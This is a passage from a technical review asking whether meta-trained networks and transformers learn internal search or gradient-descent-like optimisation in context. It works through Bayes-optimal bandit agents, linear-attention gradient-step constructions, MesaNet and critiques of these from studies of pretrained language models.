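The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours search. To illustrate Shah's position, suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that the network searches (odds of 1 to 4). They think a network that has trained successfully on these tasks would adapt with probability 0.99 if it searches and 0.95 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so seeing the network adapt raises the probability of search from 20% to 20.7%.

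Another reader starts from the same 20% but thinks that a network without search would adapt only 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 3.3, and the probability of search rises to about 45%. Scholl remarked that he could hardly imagine a maze-solver without search, which amounts to a low estimate of how often a network without search would adapt. One early commenter was at first amazed that learning could continue with frozen weights, but became less sure of his conclusions after reading Shah. He wrote that the result was perhaps evidence only for people who had not understood the theory well enough to predict it, and that he might have predicted it himself if asked.

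For bandits, the lower estimate is hard to defend, because a running score is enough for optimal play in one of the games that Wang and colleagues used, and a table with a dozen entries is enough in another. The switching behaviour in the two-step task is also weak evidence, because both a planner and an agent with stored values would show it. Mazes are a less clear case, because the number of possible layouts grows quickly with size and no network could store an answer for each. A behavioural test could therefore have a likelihood ratio well above 1 if it used a problem that compiled rules would probably not solve, such as finding an untried short cut through an unfamiliar kind of maze. The tests of 2016 and 2018 did not isolate such cases.

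## What would an ideal meta-learner compute, and would it have to search?

Another approach is to consider the best network that training could produce. If every way of computing its outputs involved a search, good enough training would have to yield a network that searches. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind worked out in 2019 that this ideal meta-learner behaves like a Bayesian statistician who knows how common each task is and infers from experience which one is at hand.

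### Why training on sampled tasks favours Bayesian inference

The argument is simplest for a network that only makes predictions, and Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, set it out in a few lines. The training program draws a task $\tau$ with probability $\psi(\tau)$, generates a sequence of observations from it, and adjusts the network to lower its log loss, which is high when the network gave a low probability to what came next. The program never reveals which task it drew. Over many draws, a sequence $x_{1:n}$ of $n$ observations therefore turns up with probability

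$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\tau} \psi(\tau)\,\tau(x_{1:n}),$$

where $\tau(x_{1:n})$ is the probability of that sequence within task $\tau$. Let $\rho(x_{1:n})$ be the probability that the network assigns to it. On average, the network's loss exceeds that of a predictor using $\xi$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\log \frac{\xi(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})}\right] \geq 0,$$

and the excess is zero only if $\rho$ and $\xi$ are the same. So $\xi$ is the single best predictor, and its forecast of the next observation $x_t$, given the earlier ones $x_{<t}$, is

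$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x_{<t})\,\tau(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $P(\tau \mid x_{<t})$ is the posterior probability of task $\tau$, meaning its probability in the light of what has happened so far.

Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. After one head, the coin is of the first kind with probability 0.9, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The network can learn to give this forecast without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it, because 82% of the training sequences that begin with a head continue with one, and a forecast of 0.82 gives the lowest loss on them.

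The network can count heads and tails and map the counts straight to a forecast, without going through the possible coins one at a time. This is called amortised inference, and it is the compiling that Branwen described, in which training does the work of inference in advance. Genewein and colleagues list two conditions for the network to match the ideal, neither of which requires it to search. Some setting of the weights must produce the Bayesian forecasts, and training must find that setting. A network without memory fails the first condition, for the reason Shah gave.

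### The best action

An agent's choices affect both its reward and what it finds out. Let $h_t$ be its history of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. Let $G_\tau(h_t, a)$ be the reward it can expect from then on in task $\tau$ if it takes action $a$ and afterwards follows the best policy available to it. That policy can depend on the history but not directly on the task, which the agent cannot see. The Bayes-optimal action is

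$$a_t^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid h_t)\, G_\tau(h_t, a),$$

the action with the highest expected reward, as in Shah's formula for a single pull, but counting all the reward still to come.

$G_\tau$ is the difficult part, because it depends on all the agent's later choices. For bandits, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, work it out recursively:

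$$Q(a \mid b) = \sum_r p(r \mid b, a)\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid b')\right].$$

Here $Q(a \mid b)$ is the value of pulling lever $a$ when $b$ is the record of results on each lever so far. The record after the new result is $b'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The average over tasks is now inside $p(r \mid b, a)$, the probability of reward $r$ given the record. $Q$ is zero once no pulls remain. Exploration has value because of the maximum inside the brackets, which lets the agent choose one lever after a win and another after a loss.

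An agent that evaluated this formula from scratch before every pull would be running a look-ahead search, and a very expensive one. With two levers, two outcomes and 20 pulls, there are 4²⁰ possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion. Mikulik and colleagues call the direct calculation intractable, and their own Bayes-optimal agent did not attempt it. They computed Gittins indices in advance, and during the game the agent only had to look them up. (For games of fixed length, this is a very good approximation rather than an exact solution.)

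### How close trained networks come

Mikulik and colleagues compared this ideal with real networks on 14 tasks, each lasting 20 steps. In ten of them, a recurrent network predicted the next result of a coin, a three-sided die or some other random source whose properties varied from episode to episode. The other four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten networks per task, which differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour. By the end, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian agents.

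The researchers then looked at the networks' internal states. For a coin, the Bayesian agent's state amounts to two counts, while the network's state was 64 numbers (512 in the bandits). The researchers fed both agents the same inputs and reduced the network's state to the size of the Bayesian agent's, two to four numbers, which kept 88% to 97% of its variation. They then trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's. On new episodes, they measured how close the translated states came to the real ones, and whether the second agent, placed in the translated state, gave the same output as the first.

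If both measures show a good match in both directions, the two agents are carrying out the same computation from step to step. Translation from the network to the Bayesian agent worked very well, but in the other direction the outputs did not always match. This is probably because the Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since the counts are equal, and a translator cannot turn one state into two. The network may be in two different states, because nothing in training pushes it to discard the order of the flips.

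The match in states is weaker evidence than it appears. In the bandits, even untrained networks often did about as well on that measure, because a large random network tends to end up in a different state after every history, and a translator can recover the counts from that state. The match in outputs matters more. The method also compares states from one step to the next and doesn't cover the computation within a step, so a network that kept the right counts would pass whether it planned ahead from them or applied a stored rule.

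*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to six kinds of task. In one, an agent chooses between two doors. One hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100, and the agent can give up 1 unit of reward to listen for the tiger first. Standard RL² agents could reach optimal policies without forming the compact Bayesian state. They had trouble when they had to give up reward to get information, as in a version of the eleven-lever bandit with less structured feedback than the one Wang and colleagues had used.

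A second design did better. One part learned to predict the next observation and reward, and condensed the history into an estimate of the hidden situation. A plain feedforward network then turned that estimate into an action. This agent learned the optimal policy even where it had to give up reward to gain information. It had no built-in planner, only an extra training signal that helped it summarise its history. On these tasks, the failures of standard agents therefore seem to come more from poor summaries than from a lack of look-ahead.

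### Tasks that change without warning

Counting works for Mikulik and colleagues' coins because each coin's bias stays the same for a whole episode. Genewein and colleagues' networks instead predicted sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumped to a new value without warning. A sequence of that length can be divided into segments in 2²⁵⁵ ways, and an ideal predictor has to weigh every division it treats as possible.

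Exact methods still exist. One of them, LIN, averages over every possible division in time that grows only with the square of the sequence's length, because it can reuse the work for a segment in every division that contains it. Another, PTW, takes even less computation. It assumes that a change occurs at the midpoint with probability one half, then assumes the same for the midpoint of each half, and so on.

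The networks included transformers and several kinds of recurrent network. On sequences generated under LIN's assumptions, every network from every random initialisation learned to perform almost exactly as well as LIN. On PTW's sequences, the best runs of every design came close to the optimum, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error. So a huge number of hypotheses does not by itself force a network to search through them, because the exact methods combine all the hypotheses into one forecast without having to choose one.

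Genewein and colleagues measured only predictions, so their networks may not have used anything like LIN or PTW internally. One result suggests that the networks had learned something less general. When the researchers extended the sequences to as many as 4,096 symbols, every network fell further behind PTW. The researchers regard this as a sign of amortised inference, but part of the shortfall arises because PTW's assumptions about where changes occur depend on the length of the sequence.

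### Departures from the ideal

The ideal always depends on the training distribution. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained transformers on a numerical prediction task where each prompt could include a description of the rule as well as worked examples, and measured how many examples a description was worth. When descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the networks came close to the Bayesian value, with the largest shortfall being 14.3 examples against 16.1. But networks trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time kept discounting them when every one was right, and got 60% of the possible value. They had no way to tell that the descriptions had improved. This is correct Bayesian behaviour with an outdated prior, much like that of Wang and colleagues' networks when the levers stopped being correlated.

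Other shortfalls occur on the training distribution itself. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) introduces the term "Bayes gap" for the distance between a trained network and the Bayesian predictor, which its theory treats as the target of training. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) measured how many extra examples transformers need to match the Bayesian method. The transformers were given noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves at up to ten frequencies, and had to predict the next point. With few examples, they were about as efficient as the Bayesian method, but to reach high accuracy they often needed 1.5 times as many examples as it did.

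A small constant error is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that the Bayesian method's error after $n$ examples is $1/n$, and the network's is $1/n + 0.01$. Both need 10 examples to reach an error of 0.11. To reach 0.03, the Bayesian method needs 34 and the network needs 50. Joo and Klabjan prove that a network can avoid such a decline only under strict conditions, such as a negligible excess error, and conclude that the problem is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their tests used up to 100 examples but training used at most 50, so unfamiliar lengths may account for some of the decline.

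The architecture may matter too. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) offers a proof that one family of recurrent models approaches the Bayesian predictor, while transformers use their data less efficiently on certain tasks. But the proof treats a transformer as a system that only fits the examples in its context, and Genewein and colleagues' transformers did better than that would suggest.

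### Does the objective resemble planning?

This theory was the main reason why Sharkey, in his essay for Conjecture, expected larger RL² agents to learn to plan. In the notation used here, he wrote the policy that training approximates as

$$P(a_t \mid h_t) = \int P(a_t \mid \tau, h_t)\, P(\tau \mid h_t)\, d\tau,$$

where $P(a_t \mid \tau, h_t)$ is the probability that $a_t$ is the optimal action if the task is $\tau$. The integral replaces a sum because tasks can vary continuously.

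No agent can consider every possible task, so Sharkey suggested that a network might approximate the integral by sampling. It would pick a few likely states of the world, predict the consequences of different actions in each, and take the action that worked best on average, weighting each state by its likelihood. These steps resemble planning. He added that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once, and that he did not know which would happen.

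A bandit with two pulls is small enough to check the argument by hand. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Taking the known arm twice earns 1.10 on average. The unknown arm pays half the time on the first pull. If it pays, the chance that it will pay again rises to 2/3, by the same formula as in Demski's third weather world, so the agent should stay with it. If it does not pay, the chance falls to 1/3 and the agent should switch. The total is

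$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108.$$

The optimal policy therefore explores, giving up 0.05 on the first pull in return for information. Like the strategy for the eleven levers, it fits in a small table, here with three entries:

| Situation | Pull |
|---|---|
| First pull | Unknown arm |
| The unknown arm paid | Unknown arm |
| The unknown arm did not pay | Known arm |

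A network that stores this table behaves exactly like one that works out the sum above before each pull.

Sharkey's sampling procedure gets this bandit wrong. In any one imagined world, the unknown arm has a definite probability, so the agent gains nothing by exploring. The known arm is better in 55% of those worlds, and an agent that follows the weighted majority takes it twice and earns 1.10. Read literally, the formula describes Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks each arm with the probability that it is the better one. This earns about 1.07 here. The formula is the right target for a network that learns to imitate experts who already know the task, but RL² agents train on reward, so their target is the Bayes-optimal policy. To reach 1.108 by planning, a network would have to predict how its own beliefs will change after each result, which Sharkey's sketch does not include.

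His sketch was only meant to be intuitive, and a better planner could repair it. The more serious weakness is that an objective determines which outputs are best but not how a network computes them. The recursion for $Q$ has the form of a look-ahead search, but Mikulik and colleagues' reference agent acted on it by looking up values in a table.

In the comments on the forum copy of the Conjecture essay, one reader guessed that agents will become dangerous planners only if people code in some ability to plan, though he acknowledged that evolution had produced humans without any such code. Sharkey tentatively disagreed, suspecting that a learned planning algorithm could be much better than a hand-written one. Neither claimed to have decisive evidence.

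### When stored answers run out

Three entries are enough because the game is tiny. The size of the table depends on what the agent has to remember. In a game of 20 pulls on two unknown levers, about 370 billion different histories could precede a choice. If the agent keeps only the number of wins and losses on each lever, there are 8,855 possible records. With 100 pulls on two levers there are 4.4 million, and with 100 pulls on ten levers there are about 2.5 × 10²², far more than any network could store.

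The problem can shrink further when the levers are independent and later rewards count for less, because each lever can then be scored by its Gittins index, which depends only on that lever's record. One lever can have only 5,050 different records after up to 99 pulls, and the same list of scores works for all ten levers. The agent still compares ten scores and pulls the lever with the highest. A strict reader might call that a search, but the scores are computed in advance and the agent doesn't predict the consequences of its choice.

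A network does not need a list of answers if a simple rule generates them. Suppose the known arm's probability in the two-pull game varies and the agent sees it each time. A table would need an entry for every possible value, but a single threshold can replace all the entries for the first pull. The agent should try the unknown arm if the known arm's probability is below 5/9. The earlier value of 0.55 was just below this threshold.

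Shortcuts like these depend on special structure. The Gittins index stops being optimal if levers are correlated or change while nobody is pulling them. Kuo and colleagues note that an exact Bayes-optimal policy is generally intractable for all but the simplest partially observable tasks. In mazes, storing answers can fail while a search program stays short. A grid of five by five squares has 40 places for an internal wall, which allows about 1.1 trillion layouts, although some of them seal off part of the maze. A program of a few lines can find a shortest route in any layout that has one, by spreading out from the start one square at a time until it reaches the target. If a network had to perform well on all these layouts, encoding such a program might take less of its capacity than storing answers, though this doesn't establish that training would favour the program.

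A network with limited capacity could also approximate the ideal by treating similar histories alike and making its mistakes in rare situations. Those mistakes would have little effect on training performance, which is averaged over the task distribution. How much performance is lost by approximating depends on the task. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent memory with a window on the last few steps, short windows hurt performance badly. Widening the window to the whole episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others it levelled off below the recurrent network's.

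A network of fixed size can do only a fixed amount of computation before each action, so it could not search the trillion histories of the 20-pull game at run time, just as it could not store a table of 10²² records. A network that searched would have to look only a few steps ahead, sample a few possibilities, or spread the work over several steps.

Prediction offers another compromise. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) recounts earlier work in which large transformers matched the Bayes-optimal predictor on mixtures of tasks, and smaller ones were hypothesised to approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent. Such a smaller network would contain an optimiser, but it would fit a model to the data in its context rather than choose among plans.

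## Which algorithms have been found in networks that learn from examples in context?

In late 2022, two groups proposed that a transformer can carry out a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, in its forward pass, the single run through its layers that turns an input into an output. Both groups tested the idea on linear regression because it has textbook solutions they could compare the networks with.

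The set-up comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each prompt lists example pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y$, and ends with a query, an input whose output the network has to predict. The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and the training program draws new weights for every prompt. The network cannot memorise the weights, so it has to work them out from the examples. The best method for this problem is least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

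### A gradient step as attention

Suppose that inputs are single numbers, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. A linear model predicts $wx$, and half its summed squared error on the examples is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right].$$

The gradient is $5w - 10$. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step moves the weight $w$ from 0 to 1, so the model predicts 3. Further steps bring the prediction closer to the least-squares answer.

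| Method | Weight | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | 3 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Three gradient steps | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Least squares | 2 | 6 |

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can produce the same numbers. For each position in the input, it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The output at a position is a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches that position's query. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs and the query is 3, the layer computes

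$$0.1 \times \left[2 \times (1 \times 3) + 4 \times (2 \times 3)\right] = 3.$$

The results agree because a gradient step from zero gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying this by the query input $x_q$ gives $\eta \sum_i y_i (x_i x_q)$, which is the attention formula.

This is "linear" attention. Standard transformers first pass the matches through a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and add up to 1. With the same keys and values, a softmax layer would output a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it could never predict more than 4.

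A second layer can take the second step if the first layer also subtracts its predictions from the example outputs, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. The weights 1 and 1.5 never appear in the network, which carries only the remaining errors and the prediction so far.

### Evidence from outputs and activations

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) first chose transformer weights by hand. One set of weights makes a transformer take one gradient step on one example, using a fixed number of layers. Another makes it solve ridge regression, a version of least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients, by taking in one example at a time. These constructions prove that a transformer can run both algorithms, but training might never find such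 weights.

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on problems with eight input numbers and compared their predictions with those of standard algorithms. The predictions of their best network, which had 16 layers, matched those of least squares almost exactly. They matched those of a single gradient step, or of averaging the nearest examples, much less closely. When there were fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fitted them perfectly. The network's predictions matched those given by the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also the conventional least-squares solution.

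When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the network's predictions shifted to those of ridge regression. The best-fitting penalty was the one that Bayesian statistics prescribes,

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the weights across tasks. If the two are equal in the example above, the weight is 10/(5 + 1) ≈ 1.67 and the prediction is 5. The network therefore behaved like the ideal meta-learner of the previous section.

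The closest match depended on the network's depth. For networks with one layer, it was a single gradient step, though not a good match. For networks with two to four layers, it was ridge regression, and for those with eight or more, it was least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to recover two quantities from the networks' activations. The first was the sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$ (10 in the example), which both gradient descent and ridge regression use. The second was the set of least-squares weights. The probes could recover the sum by about the seventh layer and the weights by about the twelfth, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. As a control, the researchers trained a network on tasks that all had the same weights, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes were significantly worse at recovering the sum from this network.

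The trained networks, however, encoded these quantities nonlinearly, unlike the constructions. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations. To show that the network uses it, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

### Evidence from the weights

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) used the simpler construction from the worked example, which needs only one linear attention layer per gradient step. (They averaged the squared error over the examples instead of summing it, which only changes the step size.) The construction has so few weights that they could compare a trained layer directly with their hand-built one.

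Researchers trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples, each containing ten input numbers. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best possible step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights visibly resembled those in the construction.

They also averaged the trained layer's weights with the hand-set ones, and the resulting layer did as well as either. This would be surprising if the two layers worked differently. When they gave the trained layer inputs from a wider range than in training, its error grew just as gradient descent's did. The worked example shows why gradient descent has trouble with larger inputs. If the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 4, past the correct value of 2.

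In another test, they applied the trained layer several times in a row, although it had been trained for a single pass. With the same damping factor on both, its error fell along the same curve as gradient descent's. This test helps to establish which loss the layer reduces, which a single step from zero cannot do. As von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *MesaNet*, linear attention also performs gradient descent on the loss of the Hopfield network, an older model of associative memory. In the worked example, that loss is $-10w$, whose gradient is −10 everywhere. The first step again moves the weight to 1, but every later step adds another 1 whatever the remaining error, whereas gradient descent on the squared error slows down as the weight approaches 2.

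Deeper networks, with two and five linear attention layers, had lower errors than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant called GD++, which also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. To match the five-layer network, the researchers had to tune a step size and a shrinking factor for every layer. Averaging the trained and hand-set weights now increased the error. Networks with softmax attention matched the construction less closely than those with linear attention, and only after slight changes to the architecture.

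Von Oswald and colleagues conclude in their 2022 paper that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", meaning that they learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass. For one linear layer, the match in weights and the interventions support part of this claim, that training leads to a gradient step. The researchers expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

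### Sequence prediction

Both groups trained their networks only on regression problems, so they were directly training them to learn from examples. Language models instead learn to predict the next item in a sequence. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) asked whether this training also produces an inner optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser, following Hubinger and colleagues.

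In the simplest of their tasks, each item $s_{t+1}$ is the previous item $s_t$ multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence has a new matrix, so a network has to estimate it from the items seen so far. The researchers hypothesised that a trained transformer does this by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is its current estimate of the matrix. Each item serves as an example input, and the next item is its output. The sequence 1, 2, 4, for instance, contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) from before, with 4 as the query. One gradient step from zero predicts 4 as the next item, and least squares predicts 8.

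The first of the two hand-built constructions extends the one-layer gradient step to sequences, but requires each item to arrive already paired with the one before it. The second uses many layers. Most of them gradually rescale the query to allow for how much the inputs vary, and a single gradient step then gives approximately the least-squares answer. In the example, the ideal rescaling divides the query by the sum of the squared inputs, $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The gradient step then multiplies the result, 4/5, by $\sum_i x_i y_i = 10$ to get 8.

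A single trained linear layer implemented the first construction almost exactly. The match was exact once the researchers allowed for a learned starting point as well as a learned step size. Training had therefore produced a small version of MAML inside the layer, though no one had programmed the inner gradient step.

For a six-layer linear network, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head (one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer) with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy. The compressed formula was still too complicated to match to the second construction, so they used probes. With each layer, the probes recovered both the upcoming item and the rescaled query more accurately, as the construction predicts. The network's error also closely followed the construction's, even though the researchers had tuned the construction's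 settings for the best performance and not to imitate the network.

Standard transformers with seven layers and softmax attention showed similar patterns. The first layer attended to the current and previous items and combined them, supplying the pairs that the constructions need. The researchers then replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the items had enough dimensions, replacing any one layer after the first had little effect on the error. This shows that these layers operate almost linearly, as gradient descent on a linear model requires, but other algorithms could share this property.

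An unusual error gives more specific evidence. The researchers took a transformer trained on sequences and gave it ordinary regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$. Its error rose at first and then fell with more examples, but it did worse than it should have. This happened because the network paired every item with the next, so it also treated $(y_1, x_2)$ as an example, although $y_1$ has nothing to do with $x_2$. Least squares applied to all neighbouring pairs had a similar error curve, including the initial rise. There would be no reason to expect the same mistake from a method that simply produced good regression answers.

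### When training finds a gradient step

The experiments don't establish whether training reliably leads to this algorithm. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that it does for a single linear attention layer trained on noiseless sequences in which $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$. They assumed that $W$ is diagonal with entries of absolute value 1, so each coordinate changes independently of the others and keeps its size.

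Training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps provably leads to a layer that takes one gradient step from zero on the squared error, if two conditions hold. The relevant weights must start at zero except where the gradient-step construction has non-zero weights, and certain averages of products of the first item's coordinates must be zero. The second condition holds, for example, if the coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean zero and finite moments.

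The result depends heavily on the first condition, which starts the layer with the form of the answer. The second condition keeps all its other weights at zero, so training only has to find the step size. Zheng and colleagues also ran simulations from random starting weights. Training again led to diagonal weights, but with a different learning rate for each dimension.

Even when both conditions hold, the layer may predict badly. If the coordinates of the first item follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the ratio of the prediction to the true next value is only 1/5 on average, however long the sequences are. A short calculation shows where this number comes from. In a long sequence, one gradient step predicts the true value of a coordinate multiplied by $\eta u^2$, where $u$ is the coordinate's size. Training looks for the step size $\eta$ that minimises the average of $u^2(1 - \eta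 u^2)^2$, and finds

$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u^4]}{\mathbb{E}[u^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The average of $\eta u^2$ is therefore 1/5. Large coordinates dominate the squared error and force the layer to take a step that is too small for ordinary ones. If every sequence instead starts with a single non-zero coordinate of the same size, one step size suits them all, and the predictions become exact as the sequences get longer.

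The second condition fails when the first item always consists of ones, and Zheng and colleagues proved that training then does not lead to plain gradient descent. Training led to plain gradient descent only when they blocked changes to the off-diagonal weights. In simulations without the block, the layer seemed to run preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before each step. So even in a very simple network, the learned algorithm depends on the training data.

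### Objections from pretrained language models

None of these networks was trained on natural language. In 2023, Dai and colleagues claimed that examples in a language model's prompt change its activations much as fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on the same examples would. This claim is much stronger than those of Akyürek's and von Oswald's groups, because it implies that the model in effect trains itself, whereas the networks in the earlier work only fit a small model that exists in their activations.

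Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), using a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and several text-classification tasks. One measure compared the direction in which the examples shifted each attention layer's output with the direction in which fine-tuning shifted it. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. On a standard set of film reviews, the trained model scored 0.05, while an untrained model, which cannot learn in context, scored 0.09. A second measure, based on changes in what the model attended to, was more favourable to the trained model on some tasks but not all.

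They also identified an obstacle in principle. Fine-tuning adjusts the early layers using errors that depend on the later ones, but in a forward pass information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. When they modified fine-tuning to respect this order, the average score on the first measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. These results are strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim, but they hardly affect the regression experiments, where the inner model is shallow and the obstacle does not arise.

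*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) also criticised the hand-built constructions. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta, the 2022 construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is not decisive, because the separate matrices can look quite different as long as certain products of them match, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out.

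Shen and colleagues' argument about order is better. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up their contributions. In the worked example, 6 and 24 make 30 either way. Language models give different answers when the examples are reordered, as Shen and colleagues confirmed on LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. Plain gradient descent on the full set therefore cannot fully explain how such a model learns in context. Any transformer that reads from left to right should depend somewhat on order, because each position can use only earlier ones. Von Oswald and colleagues noted in 2023 that, for this reason, stacking their one-step layers does not give ordinary gradient descent with several steps.

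Shen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learning on other measures and found that each changed the model's output probabilities differently. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

### Other algorithms

Researchers also disagree about the algorithm in regression networks. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) argues for gradient descent with a rescaled gradient. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss (how quickly the gradient changes). In the worked example, the gradient at zero is −10 and the curvature is 5, so a single step of 10/5 reaches the correct weight of 2. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 halves the remaining error with each step. Researchers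 can therefore try to distinguish the two methods by measuring how fast the error falls from layer to layer.

This disagreement matters less for mesa-optimisation than it might seem, because gradient descent, GD++ and second-order methods all improve a fit step by step. The second construction of von Oswald and colleagues also accounts for curvature before its final step.

Retrieval is a more fundamental alternative, because it fits no model and needs no loss. An induction head is a circuit of two attention layers that finds earlier items resembling the current one and predicts what followed them. Work on language models has linked the appearance of induction heads during training to improvements in in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that retrieval could not explain their own results, because its error rises steeply with the number of dimensions, while the error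 of least squares hardly changes. But their sequences came from linear systems, which favour a linear model. Retrieval is likely to be much more useful in natural text, which contains many phrases that repeat exactly.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples in context by kernel gradient descent. This method fits a weighted sum of similarities to the examples, so it can represent curved boundaries between classes as well as straight ones. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports at least two mechanisms in the same network. When an interrupted sequence resumes, one mechanism uses a label to recall which sequence it is, and the other continues it from the most recent items. Which mechanism a network learns can also depend on the variety of its training tasks and the length of its training, a topic covered in a later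 section. Researchers who find gradient descent in one transformer therefore can't reliably infer what another one does.

### An optimiser in the architecture

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) also introduced the "mesa-layer", which solves the least-squares problem exactly. They reasoned that if ordinary transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a single layer that solves it should help. On their artificial tasks, a network with one standard attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed standard transformers with seven layers.

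MesaNet is a language model built from a faster version of this layer. At each position $t$, the layer computes

$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert v_i - \Phi k_i \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi \Lambda \Phi^\top),$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and values, and $\Lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. (The full version also gives less weight to older items.) The layer then applies $\hat{\Phi}_t$ to the current query. It does not need to store the whole text, because two running sums are enough. In the worked example, these are $\sum_i v_i k_i = 10$ and $\sum_i k_i^2 = 5$. With a negligible penalty, the output is 10 × 3/5 = 6, the least-squares answer.

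In a real layer the second sum is a matrix, so the division becomes a system of equations. A standard iterative method, conjugate gradients, solves it in up to 30 steps. If the solver stops once the answer is accurate enough, it takes about nine steps on average, and the model predicts text equally well. In almost every layer, one or two attention heads need more steps as the text gets longer. MesaNet therefore uses more computation on harder fitting problems, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to improve its fit.

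Von Oswald and colleagues trained versions with up to a billion parameters. The largest had an average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 13.79, against 13.87 for the best competing recurrent model without a mesa-layer, and matched a transformer with the same overall design. But it scored 41.8% on tests of recalling information from the context, below the transformer's 52.3%.

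Engineers wrote MesaNet's solver and chose its squared-error loss. Training determines the keys and values, and so which features of the text the layer uses to predict which others. In the words of the MesaNet paper, training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". MesaNet is therefore an optimiser by design, like MAML. Its results do show that solving small optimisation problems inside a network is useful for predicting language, so learning such an algorithm could reduce a network's training loss, if training can find one.

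### How well this fits the definition

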